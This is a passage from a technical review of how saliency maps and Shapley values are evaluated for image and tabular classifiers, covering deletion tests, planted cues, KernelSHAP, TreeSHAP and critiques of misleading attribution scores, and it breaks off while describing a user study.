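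The arrangement of the deleted pixels also matters. A network can often guess a missing pixel from its neighbours, so deleting scattered pixels removes less information than deleting a solid region. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR10, a collection of very small photographs. With Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels were gone. Grad-CAM, whose maps are smooth, did slightly better than the paper's new method, but the difference disappeared when the researchers smoothed the new method's maps. Smoothing adds no information about the network, so the improvement was an artifact of the test.

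*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports the same "blurriness bias" in ROAR and in a related test called ROAD. This bias may explain some of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread across the image. A speckled map may therefore score poorly on ROAR either because it missed what the network uses or because it marked the right pixels too sparsely for their deletion to matter.

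### Deleting pixels without retraining

Retraining takes a lot of computation, so many researchers still delete pixels and test the original network, which means they have to choose what to put in the gaps. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared four ways to fill them, using a network that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They deleted patches in steps of 5%, starting with the most highlighted, and recorded the network's confidence at each step. The score is the area under the confidence curve, so a lower score means confidence fell faster and the map was more faithful.

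Three of the four options paint over a patch with black, white, or the darkest value in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, is possible because the network is a transformer, which cuts each image into patches that exchange information. Masking excludes a patch from that exchange, so it doesn't have to be painted over. The table gives scores for four of the methods and for deleting patches in random order.

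| Order of deletion | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

When patches were deleted by covering them in black, every method scored about the same as random deletion. The black was far darker than anything in the scans, so the classifier's confidence probably collapsed whichever patches were covered. When attention masking was used instead, the same maps scored clearly better than random. Someone who ran only the black-patch test would have mistaken its flaw for a failure of all the methods.

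In Poolpol and colleagues' results, the way pixels are replaced has the largest effect on whether the test can separate good maps from random ones. The paper also concludes that the ranking of methods depends strongly on this choice, but its figures support a narrower claim. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, which combines gradients with the transformer's attention weights, have the two lowest scores in every column, and the differences between the two are within the margin of error.

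A second problem arises in comparing methods that explain a particular class with methods that produce one map for all classes. Averaging Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes and ignoring the sign of the gradients raised its score under attention masking from 0.336 to 0.475, which is not clearly better than random deletion. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage in such comparisons may therefore come from being given the class to explain.

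The study tested only one network, which classified just 57% of 116 test scans correctly. A map can faithfully describe a poor classifier, so low accuracy doesn't invalidate the scores, but a better classifier might produce a different ranking. One example, a malignant scan, suggests that maps shouldn't be judged by how neat they look. Grad-CAM's map of it was more diffuse than those of the other class-specific methods, although Grad-CAM was one of the two most faithful methods overall.

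### Maps that change when they should not

Critics also object that adding a little noise to an image can change its saliency map a great deal. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, argue that the usual tests can wrongly attribute a weakness of the network to the saliency method. If the noise changes which object the network identifies, the map ought to change too. In one of their examples, noise of up to 0.05 per pixel made the network misclassify about half of the noisy images, and noise of up to 0.06 raised the figure to 85%.

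One proposed method compares maps only between images that look alike and receive the same class with nearly the same score, and trains a generative network for each image to produce such neighbours. This rules out a large change in the score as the reason two maps differ, although a network can reach the same score from different evidence. However, the network does not cause all instability. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that other researchers have altered images so that the map changed arbitrarily while the output stayed the same. A person looking at such a map cannot tell that a nearly identical image with the same output would have given a different one.

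Maps can also change as a network is trained further. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes, first adjusting only the final layers and then the deeper ones as well. They measured how much the regions highlighted by the maps overlapped between the two phases, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical regions), on 2,430 X-rays that all three networks had classified correctly both times.

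With LayerCAM, a descendant of Grad-CAM, InceptionV3 had the most stable maps, with an overlap of 0.777 against 0.699 for DenseNet201. With Grad-CAM++, another descendant, DenseNet201 had the higher overlap, at 0.690 against 0.643 for InceptionV3. For COVID-19 cases, InceptionV3's overlap was 0.720 with LayerCAM and only 0.404 with Grad-CAM++. A hospital that wanted the network with the more stable maps would therefore choose differently depending on the method it used.

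Elangovan and Ting describe this as a complete reversal, but the third network, ResNet50V2, came last with both methods. It is also unclear whether stability was desirable here, since the second phase of training improved the networks and may have changed what they relied on. The result does support their main recommendation that anyone who claims a network's explanations are stable should name the method or show that the claim holds for several. Each overlap figure may be accurate for its own method, but they warn against generalizing from it to other methods.

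### Planting a cue

Another way to test saliency maps against a known right answer is to plant a cue in the training images, such as a symbol that always accompanies one class. Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022) object in *Do Explanations Explain?* that the network may not use the cue. A map that ignores the symbol may therefore be correct.

One way to test a saliency method is to leave the network unchanged and construct an image for which part of the correct attribution is known. Researchers start with random noise and adjust a small patch until it raises the score of a chosen class. They then adjust a second patch until it has no effect on that score, whether or not the first patch is present. A correct attribution must assign zero to the second patch. However, the test only covers noise images with two artificial patches, and a method might behave differently on photographs.

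Khakzar and colleagues also build pairs of patches in which either patch alone is enough to produce the full score. Removing just one leaves the score unchanged, so a method that scores patches by removing them one at a time would give both zero. They would prefer each patch to get equal credit. Deletion tests would also mislead here, because a map that correctly highlights one of the two patches would seem to have highlighted something irrelevant.

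In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested 16 attribution methods using trojans, which are faults deliberately trained into a network. A small trigger pasted onto any picture makes the network output a class the attacker chose. Because the trigger reliably changes the output, there is little doubt that the network uses it. They measured the average per-pixel difference between each attribution map and an ideal map that is 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere.

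Most methods usually did better than an edge detector, but all except occlusion usually did worse than a blank map with a score of 0 everywhere. Occlusion is a simple method that covers one part of the picture at a time and records the change in output.

A saliency map can score worse than a blank map and still reveal the trigger. Suppose a trigger covers 5% of a picture. A blank map is wrong by 1 on that 5%, so its average error is 0.05. A map that scores 0.5 on the trigger and 0.1 everywhere else has an average error of 0.12, but anyone looking at it would see the trigger at once. Its error is higher because the measure counts faint scores across the background, which a person may ignore. On the other hand, a map can beat a blank one by marking a single correct pixel and nothing else. The result shows that most of the maps were untidy, but not whether they would have helped someone find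 the trigger.

Whether a saliency map misleads depends partly on whether the person reading it knows what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks that verifiably relied on a planted cue and tested whether explanations would reveal it to a user who did not suspect it. They found the methods ineffective for this, especially when the cue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution maps also sometimes made it look as if a network relied on a planted cue when it did not.

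Finding unsuspected faults is one of the main reasons to look at saliency maps, so it is a serious limitation that the maps can miss them. They do reveal some. Lapuschkin and colleagues found a source tag they were not looking for, and sorting many maps uncovered the aeroplane padding they had missed by eye. Both cues occupied a particular part of the picture, which a map can highlight, but a map cannot mark a property of the whole image. If a COVID-19 detector relied on the sharpness of an X-ray, its map might still centre on the lungs, and a doctor could easily take that as evidence that the detector had found disease.

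## How are Shapley values computed for a tabular classifier, and what do they reveal?

Many tabular classifiers are collections of decision trees, whose output jumps between fixed values and so has no useful gradient. Shapley attribution doesn't need gradients because it compares the model's outputs when different sets of features are known.

### The formula and its axioms

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised the Shapley value in the early 1950s to divide a group's earnings among its members. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's share is the rise in profit when they join the colleagues already there, averaged over every order in which the staff could arrive. For a model, the features take the employees' place.

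Let n be the number of features, and let v(S) be the coalition payoff, the number assigned to a set S of known features. The Shapley value of feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The first bracket is the share of all feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second is the change in payoff when feature i becomes known.

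*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) uses a sickness score that is 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. For a patient with both, if the fever is counted first, it adds 5 and the cough then subtracts 3. If the cough is counted first, it adds 5 and the fever subtracts 3. Averaging over the two orders gives each symptom a Shapley value of (5 − 3)/2 = 1, and the two values add up to the patient's score of 2. When Lundberg and Lee asked people to divide the score between the symptoms, the answers agreed with the Shapley values much more closely than with the values from competing methods.

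The usual argument for the formula is that it is the only one that satisfies a short list of axioms. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) discusses one version of this list. Efficiency is another name for completeness. Symmetry requires equal scores for features that play interchangeable roles. Dummy requires a score of zero for a feature that never makes a difference. Linearity means that the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores.

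Lundberg and Lee replace some of these with consistency. If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are known, the feature's score must not fall. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) found in *Explainable AI for Trees* that an existing method for decision trees violated this. The method considered features only in the order in which the tree tested them, and making a model rely more on a feature could lower that feature's score.

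### Three coalition payoffs

We must define v(S) before applying the formula to a model, because most models need a value in every column. For example, a loan model has no output for an applicant whose age is blank. Researchers commonly fill the blanks in one of three ways. In the formulas below, f is the model, x is the case to explain, and R is the set of features outside S.

The simplest way is to copy the missing values from a single baseline row b:

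v(S) = f(x_S, b_R)

This choice produced the equal split for the toy network that returns the smaller of its two inputs. With a baseline of 0 for both inputs, the output stays at 0 until both are known, so each input gets the full credit in one of the two orders.

Choosing the baseline row is the hard part. Chen, Covert and colleagues use the example of a linear model with a column for gender and a baseline of zeros. A man's gender scores 0 if the column codes men as 0, but −10 if it codes them as 1, even though the two versions of the model make identical predictions. Using an average row as the baseline avoids this problem, but that row describes a person who is half male and half female.

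The marginal payoff uses many rows instead of one. It fills the blanks from each row in turn and averages the outputs:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

The calculation draws the rows from the whole dataset regardless of the known values, so it will sometimes fill in a 19-year-old applicant's "years of employment" from a 60-year-old's row.

The conditional payoff averages only over cases that agree with the known values:

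v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

The 19-year-old now gets the employment histories of other 19-year-olds.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional payoff. Because this is hard to compute, they suggested approximating it by assuming that the features are independent, which in practice gives the marginal payoff. Two sets of "SHAP values" may therefore be different quantities. Some papers also call marginal values "interventional" and conditional values "observational", which adds to the confusion.

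### A copied feature

Suppose a model outputs 10·x₁. A second column, x₂, always equals x₁, and both are 0 or 1 with equal chance. The case to explain is (1, 1), for which the output is 10. The average output is 5, so the Shapley values divide the difference of 5 between the two features.

| Known features | Marginal payoff | Conditional payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| x₁ only | 10 | 10 |
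| x₂ only | 5 | 10 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

The payoffs differ only in the third row. The marginal calculation draws x₁ from the whole dataset, so x₁ is 0 half the time and the average output is 5. The conditional calculation keeps only rows with x₂ = 1, where x₁ is always 1.

With the marginal payoff, x₁ adds 5 whether it comes first or second, and x₂ adds nothing, so the scores are 5 and 0. With the conditional payoff, whichever feature comes first adds 5 and the other adds nothing. Each feature comes first in half of the orders, so both score 2.5.

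The conditional scores satisfy the Dummy axiom even though they credit x₂, which the model ignores. The axiom applies to v, and with the conditional payoff, learning x₂ changes v. Both pairs of scores satisfy every axiom for their own payoff. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the uniqueness result gives no reason to prefer one set of scores, because each payoff has its own unique answer.

A second model that outputs 10·x₂ agrees with the first on every row that can occur. Its conditional scores are again 2.5 and 2.5, so these scores can't show which column a model uses. Its marginal scores are 0 and 5. The marginal calculation can separate the two models because it runs them on rows such as (0, 1), which never occur in the data. *shapr* (2025), which describes software for conditional values, warns that such implausible rows can make marginal values misleading when features depend strongly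 on one another.

### True to the model or true to the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the right payoff depends on what the user wants to know. Marginal values are "true to the model" and suit questions about which columns the model's calculation uses. Conditional values, which are "true to the data", suit questions about which columns carry information about the output, whether or not the model uses them.

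Researchers trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. They then included body mass index (BMI) in the explanation, although the model had no access to it. BMI's marginal Shapley value was zero, but its conditional Shapley value was not, because BMI is correlated with the model's inputs.

Sundararajan and Najmi consider this kind of result a serious defect. If a bank removes a protected characteristic from its model, an auditor who computes conditional values may wrongly conclude that the model still uses it. Chen, Janizek and colleagues see a possible use in the same result, since a model can depend on an excluded characteristic through other columns, though they concede that a plain correlation analysis could find those columns. Both views seem right, and an auditor who knows which payoff produced the scores can avoid the mistake.

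*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a different kind of audit, which trains a second classifier to guess a person's protected group from the Shapley values of the first model's decision. If the first model favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another, approval rates can be equal, yet the second classifier can still detect the difference. But it would also succeed if the groups differed in a relevant qualification, so detection alone doesn't show that the difference is unjustified.

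Chen, Janizek and colleagues tested the two payoffs on a logistic regression that predicts default on LendingClub loans. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and set up to ten of them to their averages, one at a time. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This result of intervening on the model's inputs was almost guaranteed, because a feature's marginal value in a linear model is its weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the score changes when the feature is set to its average. The test confirms that marginal values describe the model, but not that an applicant who changed those features would be more likely to repay.

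Conditional values did better in a test that used activity measurements for 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of those genes. The model was a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one column from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional value recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal value, because a gene that the lasso had left out could still receive credit. Marginal values gave similar results with a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes, so choosing a different model can also address the problem.

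### The cost of exact calculation

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the payoff of every set of features. Ten features have 1,024 sets, and 79 features have about 6 × 10²³. Computing the marginal payoff of each set also requires running the model on many rows.

Another problem with the conditional payoff is that few rows may match the known values. Chen, Covert and colleagues give the example of a height of 5.879 feet, which perhaps nobody else in the dataset shares. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the extreme case where every value in a row is unique. As soon as any feature is known, the only matching row is the case itself, so the first feature in each order gets all the credit. Every feature then gets the same score when averaged over the orders, whatever the model does. Adding a tiny amount of noise to a dataset is enough to cause this.

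Analysts therefore have to estimate the conditional distribution. They can use rows that match approximately, assume the data follow a bell-shaped distribution, or train another network to fill in missing values. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses networks already trained on many other tables. All these estimates introduce error that is hard to measure because the true distribution is usually unknown.

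### Estimating the values with KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP reduces the number of sets to evaluate by turning the problem into a regression. Each set S of known features becomes one data point. Its inputs are n zeros and ones that record which features are known, and its outcome is the payoff v(S). The method fits a linear model to these points, and the coefficients are the estimated Shapley values.

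The result depends on how much weight each point gets. Lundberg and Lee proved that the coefficients equal the Shapley values if the regression includes every set and gives S the weight:

(n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|)]

C(n, |S|) is the number of sets of the same size as S. With ten features, a set of one feature has 70 times the weight of a set of five. Very small and very large sets get the most weight because they come closest to showing the effect of adding or removing a single feature. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty set and the full set, so the fitted line must pass through both points exactly, which guarantees completeness.

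In the copied-feature example, the line must start at 5 when neither feature is known and reach 10 when both are known, so the two coefficients must add up to 5. With the marginal payoffs, coefficients of 5 and 0 fit all four points exactly. With the conditional payoffs, each feature alone raises the payoff by 5, and no two coefficients that add up to 5 can match both increases. The two single-feature points have equal weight, so the best fit gives each feature a coefficient of 2.5.

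In practice, KernelSHAP runs the regression on a random sample of sets. Each sampled payoff helps estimate all the coefficients, so the method needs fewer runs of the model, but the scores vary from one sample to the next. Chen, Covert and colleagues measured the error on models whose exact values they could calculate. A version of KernelSHAP that pairs each sampled set with the set of all the other features was the most accurate for 10 and 79 features. For 280 features, methods that took more samples for the features with the noisiest estimates were more accurate.

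*Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) improves the sampling by first picking a size at random and then a set of features of that size. It proves a bound on the error, and in its experiments this small change halved KernelSHAP's error on average. More samples or better sampling make the estimate more precise, but they can't correct a wrong choice of payoff.

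### Why TreeSHAP is fast

A decision tree sends each row through a series of tests, such as whether age is over 60, until the row reaches a leaf that holds a number. TreeSHAP uses this structure to calculate Shapley values without evaluating every subset of features.

Suppose a tree has a leaf with the value 6 that a row reaches only if age is over 60 and blood pressure is above 140. If the case passes both tests and a baseline row fails both, the leaf contributes 6 to the payoff when both features are known and nothing otherwise, so each feature gets 3. Features that the path does not test get zero from this leaf, so the program can ignore them. In general, the program only has to count the features on the path for which only the case passes the test and those for which only the baseline row does. A short formula turns the two counts into scores.

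The program sums the scores over all leaves and averages them over the baseline rows. Linearity also lets it sum scores across trees. Chen, Covert and colleagues report that this version, Interventional TreeSHAP, gives exact baseline and marginal values for the chosen rows, in time proportional to the size of the trees and the number of rows.

A second version, path-dependent TreeSHAP, does not need baseline rows. When it reaches a test on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training rows that took each one. This approximates the conditional payoff, sometimes poorly. A tree for the copied-feature model would test only x₁. If only x₂ is known, TreeSHAP follows both branches and gets an average of 5, but the true conditional payoff is 10. It therefore assigns 5 to x₁ and 0 to x₂, which is the marginal answer.

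TreeSHAP made it practical for Lundberg and colleagues to score both individual features and pairs of features in their kidney disease model, which had 333 features. They estimated that sampling methods would have needed almost two days of processor time to score individual features with acceptable precision, and that scoring pairs as well would have taken more than three years.

This speed depends on the kind of model and on the target scalar. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) proves that baseline and marginal values are tractable for tree-ensemble regressors, but intractable for tree-ensemble classifiers and a range of neural networks. This is consistent with using TreeSHAP on classifiers, because TreeSHAP can explain the score a classifier gets by adding up its trees. The final yes-or-no label is not a sum, so adding up the scores of separate trees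 does not explain it.

### What the values showed about medical models

Lundberg and colleagues used TreeSHAP on several medical models. In one experiment, they took real health records and simulated an outcome that depended only on age and BMI, so they knew which features a model should use. They then changed the effect of BMI in steps from linear to curved. As the curvature increased, Shapley values showed that a linear model relied increasingly on irrelevant features, while a tree-based model relied on age and BMI throughout. The linear model couldn't represent the curve, so it used other features to approximate it.

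They also trained a model on real outcomes, using 79 features of 14,407 Americans to predict their risk of death over about twenty years. Plotting each person's blood pressure against its Shapley value reproduced the known point where risk begins to rise. The plot also showed that the same high reading raised the predicted risk more for younger people than for older ones, a difference that a single score for the whole population would have hidden. Agreement with established medicine makes the model more credible, but the Shapley values still describe only its predictions and do not show how much a patient's risk would fall if a doctor lowered their blood pressure.

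The best-checked use involved a model that predicts how long hospital procedures will take, with 2,185 features and data on 147,000 procedures. Lundberg and colleagues trained it on the first year of data and simulated its use in the hospital over the next three. They attributed the prediction's squared error to the features, rather than the prediction itself. A positive value then means that a feature made the prediction worse, and a plot over time can show when a feature starts to increase the error.

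To simulate a fault, they made two operating rooms, 6 and 13, trade labels from a point two-thirds of the way into the data. The swap was not visible in the model's overall error, but the plot for room 6 changed clearly at that point. The plot for general anaesthesia also had a spike that they had not introduced. They traced it to a previously unnoticed, temporary configuration problem in the hospital's electronic records.

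A third plot showed that information about atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, made the predictions more accurate at first, but gradually became less useful and eventually made them worse. The team found that new technology and staffing changes had altered how long a common treatment for the condition took.

In each case, the Shapley values pointed to a particular column and time, and the researchers could confirm the cause from evidence outside the model, which is stronger support than a plausible-looking ranking. But the team worked with past data, and we can't tell from three successes how many faults the plots would miss or how many harmless spikes a hospital would have to investigate among 2,185 features.

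## When do Shapley values mislead about a tabular classifier?

When a Shapley value pointed to a faulty column in the hospital model, the researchers could look for the cause in the hospital's records. A loan officer or fraud analyst may have only the Shapley values. The feature with the largest value may not be the main reason for the prediction, even if the values are exact, though it's natural to read it that way. A Shapley value averages over situations in which other features are unknown, and some of those may have little to do with the case being explained.

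### An irrelevant feature with the largest score

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) bases its criticism on classifiers small enough to work through by hand. One has four binary features. It outputs 0 for the rows (0,0,0,0), (0,0,1,1) and (0,1,0,1), and 1 for the other thirteen. The case to explain is (0,0,0,1), which it classifies as 1.

Suppose the classifier decides on loans, 1 means approval, and x₁ records whether the applicant has a guarantor. All three rejected rows have x₁ = 0, so the classifier approves everyone with a guarantor. This applicant has no guarantor, but the classifier still approves the loan.

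Huang and Marques-Silva look for sufficient sets of features. A set is sufficient if fixing its features at the applicant's values guarantees the same output, whatever values the other features take. It is minimal if removing any feature would break that guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

Fixing x₂, x₃ and x₄ guarantees approval with or without a guarantor. All three are necessary, because each rejected row differs from this applicant in exactly one of them. They form the only minimal sufficient set, so x₁ is irrelevant. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) adds that an irrelevant feature never appears in a minimal set of changes that would alter the output. Here, changing any one of x₂, x₃ and x₄ would lead to rejection, while changing only x₁ would leave the applicant approved.

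The Shapley calculation treats all 16 rows as equally likely. This table shows how the average output changes when x₁ = 0 becomes known:

| Other features already known | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13/16 | 10/16 | −3/16 |
| Any one | 12/16 | 8/16 | −4/16 |
| Any two | 12/16 | 8/16 | −4/16 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 0 |

x₁ is equally likely to come first, second, third or last, so its Shapley value is the average of the four changes, about −0.172. The other three features play interchangeable roles and get about 0.120 each. If we rank the features by the size of their scores, the irrelevant one comes first.

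Huang and Marques-Silva checked every row of all 65,536 classifiers with four binary features. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in about 10% of cases, and 62% of the classifiers had at least one such case. Every irrelevant feature outranked every relevant one, as in the loan example, in just over 1,500 of about a million cases. Most of these classifiers are arbitrary tables that nobody would train, but the problem also appeared in classifiers trained on six public datasets with six to ten binary features. It affected 3% to 59% of cases, depending on the dataset, and more than half in three of the datasets.

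The exact counterexamples are much smaller than real classifiers. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) argues that they have to be, because exact Shapley values can't realistically be calculated for most complex classifiers. That is a fair reason to use small examples, but it leaves open how often the problem occurs in a model with hundreds of columns.

### What the argument refutes

The approval does not depend on the lack of a guarantor, but learning that an applicant has no guarantor lowers the chance of approval. The Shapley value of −0.172 describes that decrease. It is correct to read the value as meaning that the missing guarantor counted against the applicant, but a reader who ignores the minus sign could mistake it for the main reason for the approval.

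The example shows that a larger Shapley score doesn't always mean greater logical relevance. It doesn't refute the Shapley formula, because knowing x₁ changes the payoff for most sets of features, so the Dummy axiom doesn't require x₁ to have a score of zero. Switching between the marginal and conditional payoffs wouldn't change the scores, because the two payoffs are identical when features are independent, as they are here.

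Huang and Marques-Silva can reply that supporters of Shapley values encouraged this assumption. They quote an early paper's claim that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" gets a contribution of zero. But "influence" is ambiguous, and the guarantor has influence in only one of the word's two senses.

In a later paper, *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) keep the Shapley formula and attribute the misleading scores to the payoff. They call scores misleading if an irrelevant feature gets a nonzero score or a relevant feature gets zero. By this definition, almost any method designed to measure something other than logical relevance counts as misleading, so the definition assumes much of what is in dispute.

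Zheng and Raskutti (2026) distinguish attribution from feature selection in *MinShap*. In their example, X₁ influences X₂, X₂ influences X₃, and only X₃ directly influences the outcome. X₁ and X₂ add no information once X₃ is known, but their Shapley values are still 2/6 and 5/6, against 11/6 for X₃, because they help predict the outcome when X₃ is unknown. To select features, Zheng and Raskutti replace the average contribution with the smallest one, which is zero for both X₁ and X₂. They still consider the average a sensible measure of contribution. Their example concerns predicting outcomes across a population, so it doesn't settle the dispute about single predictions, but the distinction between attribution and selection applies there too.

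*Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) makes a related criticism that does not depend on the logical definition of relevance. It considers a model that uses one pair of features in some cases and a different pair in others. For example, a model might price flats by floor area and storey, and houses by plot size and age. This model ignores age when it prices a flat. But if half the properties are houses, each extra year of age lowers a house's price by £1,000, and the features are independent, then age gets a Shapley value of −£5,000 for a flat 20 years older than the average property. This is because age becomes known before the type of property in half of the orders, while there is still a 50% chance that the property is a house.

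Shapley values can give age credit for a flat's predicted price even when the model uses age only for houses. This does not violate the Dummy axiom, because age affects some of the model's predictions, but an owner who asks why the model gave the flat a low price would get a wrong answer. Amoukou and Brunel propose grouping cases in which the same features matter and measuring importance within each group.

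### A payoff based on guarantees

Létoffé and colleagues propose a payoff that uses sufficient sets instead of average outputs:

v(S) = 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the output, and 0 otherwise

In the loan example, the payoff stays at 0 until x₂, x₃ and x₄ are all known, so each of them scores 1/3 and the guarantor scores 0. With this payoff, a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. For models that output a number, the user decides how large a change counts as a different output.

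The new scores leave out some useful information. They can't be negative, so they never show that something counted against the applicant.

They are also hard to compute for complex models, because testing whether a set of features is sufficient means considering every possible value of the others. nuSHAP, the software that Létoffé and colleagues describe, avoids this by checking only a sample of rows, which may be the training data. But if no other row in the sample has the applicant's exact income, income alone counts as sufficient, even if the model ignores it. Unique values cause the same problem for the conditional payoff.

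Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP's rankings with those of the SHAP software on 11 datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top features. The average overlap ranged from 0 for images of handwritten digits to 0.84 for a small dataset of iris flowers. They describe these results as "essentially no correlation", which fits the digits but not the flowers. Two methods with different payoffs should often disagree, and the comparison doesn't show which ranking is more useful.

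### Contributions that cancel

A feature can also get a Shapley value of zero when it matters a great deal. Létoffé and colleagues give an example with two binary features. The model outputs 1 whenever x₁ is 1. When x₁ is 0, it outputs −1/2 if x₂ is 0 and 3/2 if x₂ is 1. For the input (1,1), x₁ gets a value of zero, even though x₁ being 1 is enough to guarantee the output.

With all four rows equally likely, the average output is 3/4. Learning x₁ first raises the average to 1, a change of +1/4. Learning x₂ first raises it to 5/4, and learning x₁ then lowers it to 1, a change of −1/4. The two changes for x₁ cancel, so its Shapley value is 0 and x₂ gets the whole 1/4. Létoffé and colleagues obtain the same kind of result with continuous models, so sudden jumps in the output are not the cause.

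Amoukou and Brunel point out that this can happen because the payoff for a single prediction may rise or fall as more features become known. The share of variance that a set of features explains can't fall when a feature is added, so contributions to it can't cancel, but it describes the model's behaviour over a whole population. For a single prediction, an analyst could look at the separate changes before averaging them. This would distinguish a feature with changes of +1/4 and −1/4 from one that never changes the payoff, even though both score zero.

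### Suppressor variables

A feature can get credit even if it is unrelated to what the model predicts. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, use the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. The measured glucose follows this equation:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrate + 40 × diabetes + noise

The diabetes variable is 1 for the 15% of patients who have diabetes and 0 for the rest. The carbohydrate in a patient's breakfast averages 60 and is unrelated to whether the patient has diabetes.

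Take a patient with a glucose reading of 135 and a carbohydrate intake of 100, and let the payoff be the probability of diabetes given the known features. Using the spread that Martin and Haufe assume for breakfasts and noise, the probabilities are:

| Known features | Probability of diabetes |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| Carbohydrate only | 15% |
| Glucose only | 37% |
| Both | 0.3% |

The large breakfast is enough to explain the high reading without diabetes. Adding carbohydrate before the reading doesn't change the predicted probability, but adding it after the reading lowers the probability by 37 percentage points. Its Shapley value is the average of these two changes, about −18 points. A careless reader might conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

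Carbohydrate is a suppressor variable here because it improves the prediction by accounting for irrelevant variation in another feature. A good model should use it, and a developer checking which columns the model uses would want it to have a score. But that score isn't evidence about what causes or prevents the disease.

Martin and Haufe's remedy, cc-Shapley (short for "causal context Shapley"), changes how the other features enter the calculation. Ordinary Shapley values measure what breakfast reveals about diabetes given an observed glucose level of 135, whereas cc-Shapley measures what breakfast would reveal if someone intervened to set the level to 135. The intervention breaks the link between glucose and its usual causes, so breakfast reveals nothing about diabetes, and carbohydrate scores zero.

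The method's scores may no longer satisfy completeness. In this example, glucose keeps its ordinary score of about +4 points, although the patient's probability of diabetes falls by nearly 15 points. The method also requires a correct diagram of which variables cause which, and it assumes that no unmeasured variable influences several of them. Data alone generally can't supply such a diagram. Scoring each feature separately would also give carbohydrate a zero without a diagram, but it would miss features that matter only in combination.

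### Unrealistic combinations

The marginal payoff can run a model on rows that never occur, so a single odd output on such a row can dominate the scores. Suppose a dataset records whether people are retired and whether they draw a pension. The two columns always agree, and half the people are retired and draw a pension. A risk model outputs 10 for these people and 0 for everyone else in the data. The model was never trained on a pensioner who isn't retired, and it happens to output 100 for that combination. It outputs 0 for a retired person without a pension.

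For a retired pensioner, the marginal payoff is 5 when neither feature is known, 5 when only retirement is known, 55 when only the pension is known, and 10 when both are known. Retirement therefore scores −22.5 and the pension scores +27.5. Both scores are larger in absolute value than any risk the model gives to a real person, and they come mainly from an output that no real person will receive. The conditional payoff would give each feature 2.5, but it can give a nonzero score to a column that the model ignores, as in the copied-feature example.

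Logical relevance has a similar weakness. In the loan example, x₂ is relevant only because the classifier would reject (0,1,0,1). If no such applicant could exist, fixing x₃ and x₄ would guarantee approval, so x₂ would be irrelevant. Huang and Marques-Silva acknowledge that their explanations implicitly assume that all inputs are possible and equally likely.

### Do the scores help people make decisions?

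In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested whether Shapley values help people assess risk and whether the choice of payoff matters. Most of the team work at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company. Their 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. The cases came from four public datasets on maternal health, credit and income, and one private dataset of financial transactions.

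Participants saw the details of a case and the model's risk score, usually with a bar chart of Shapley values and a short explanation in words. They decided whether the case was a risk and rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation. The researchers randomly varied which of eight payoffs produced the values and showed some cases without an explanation for comparison.

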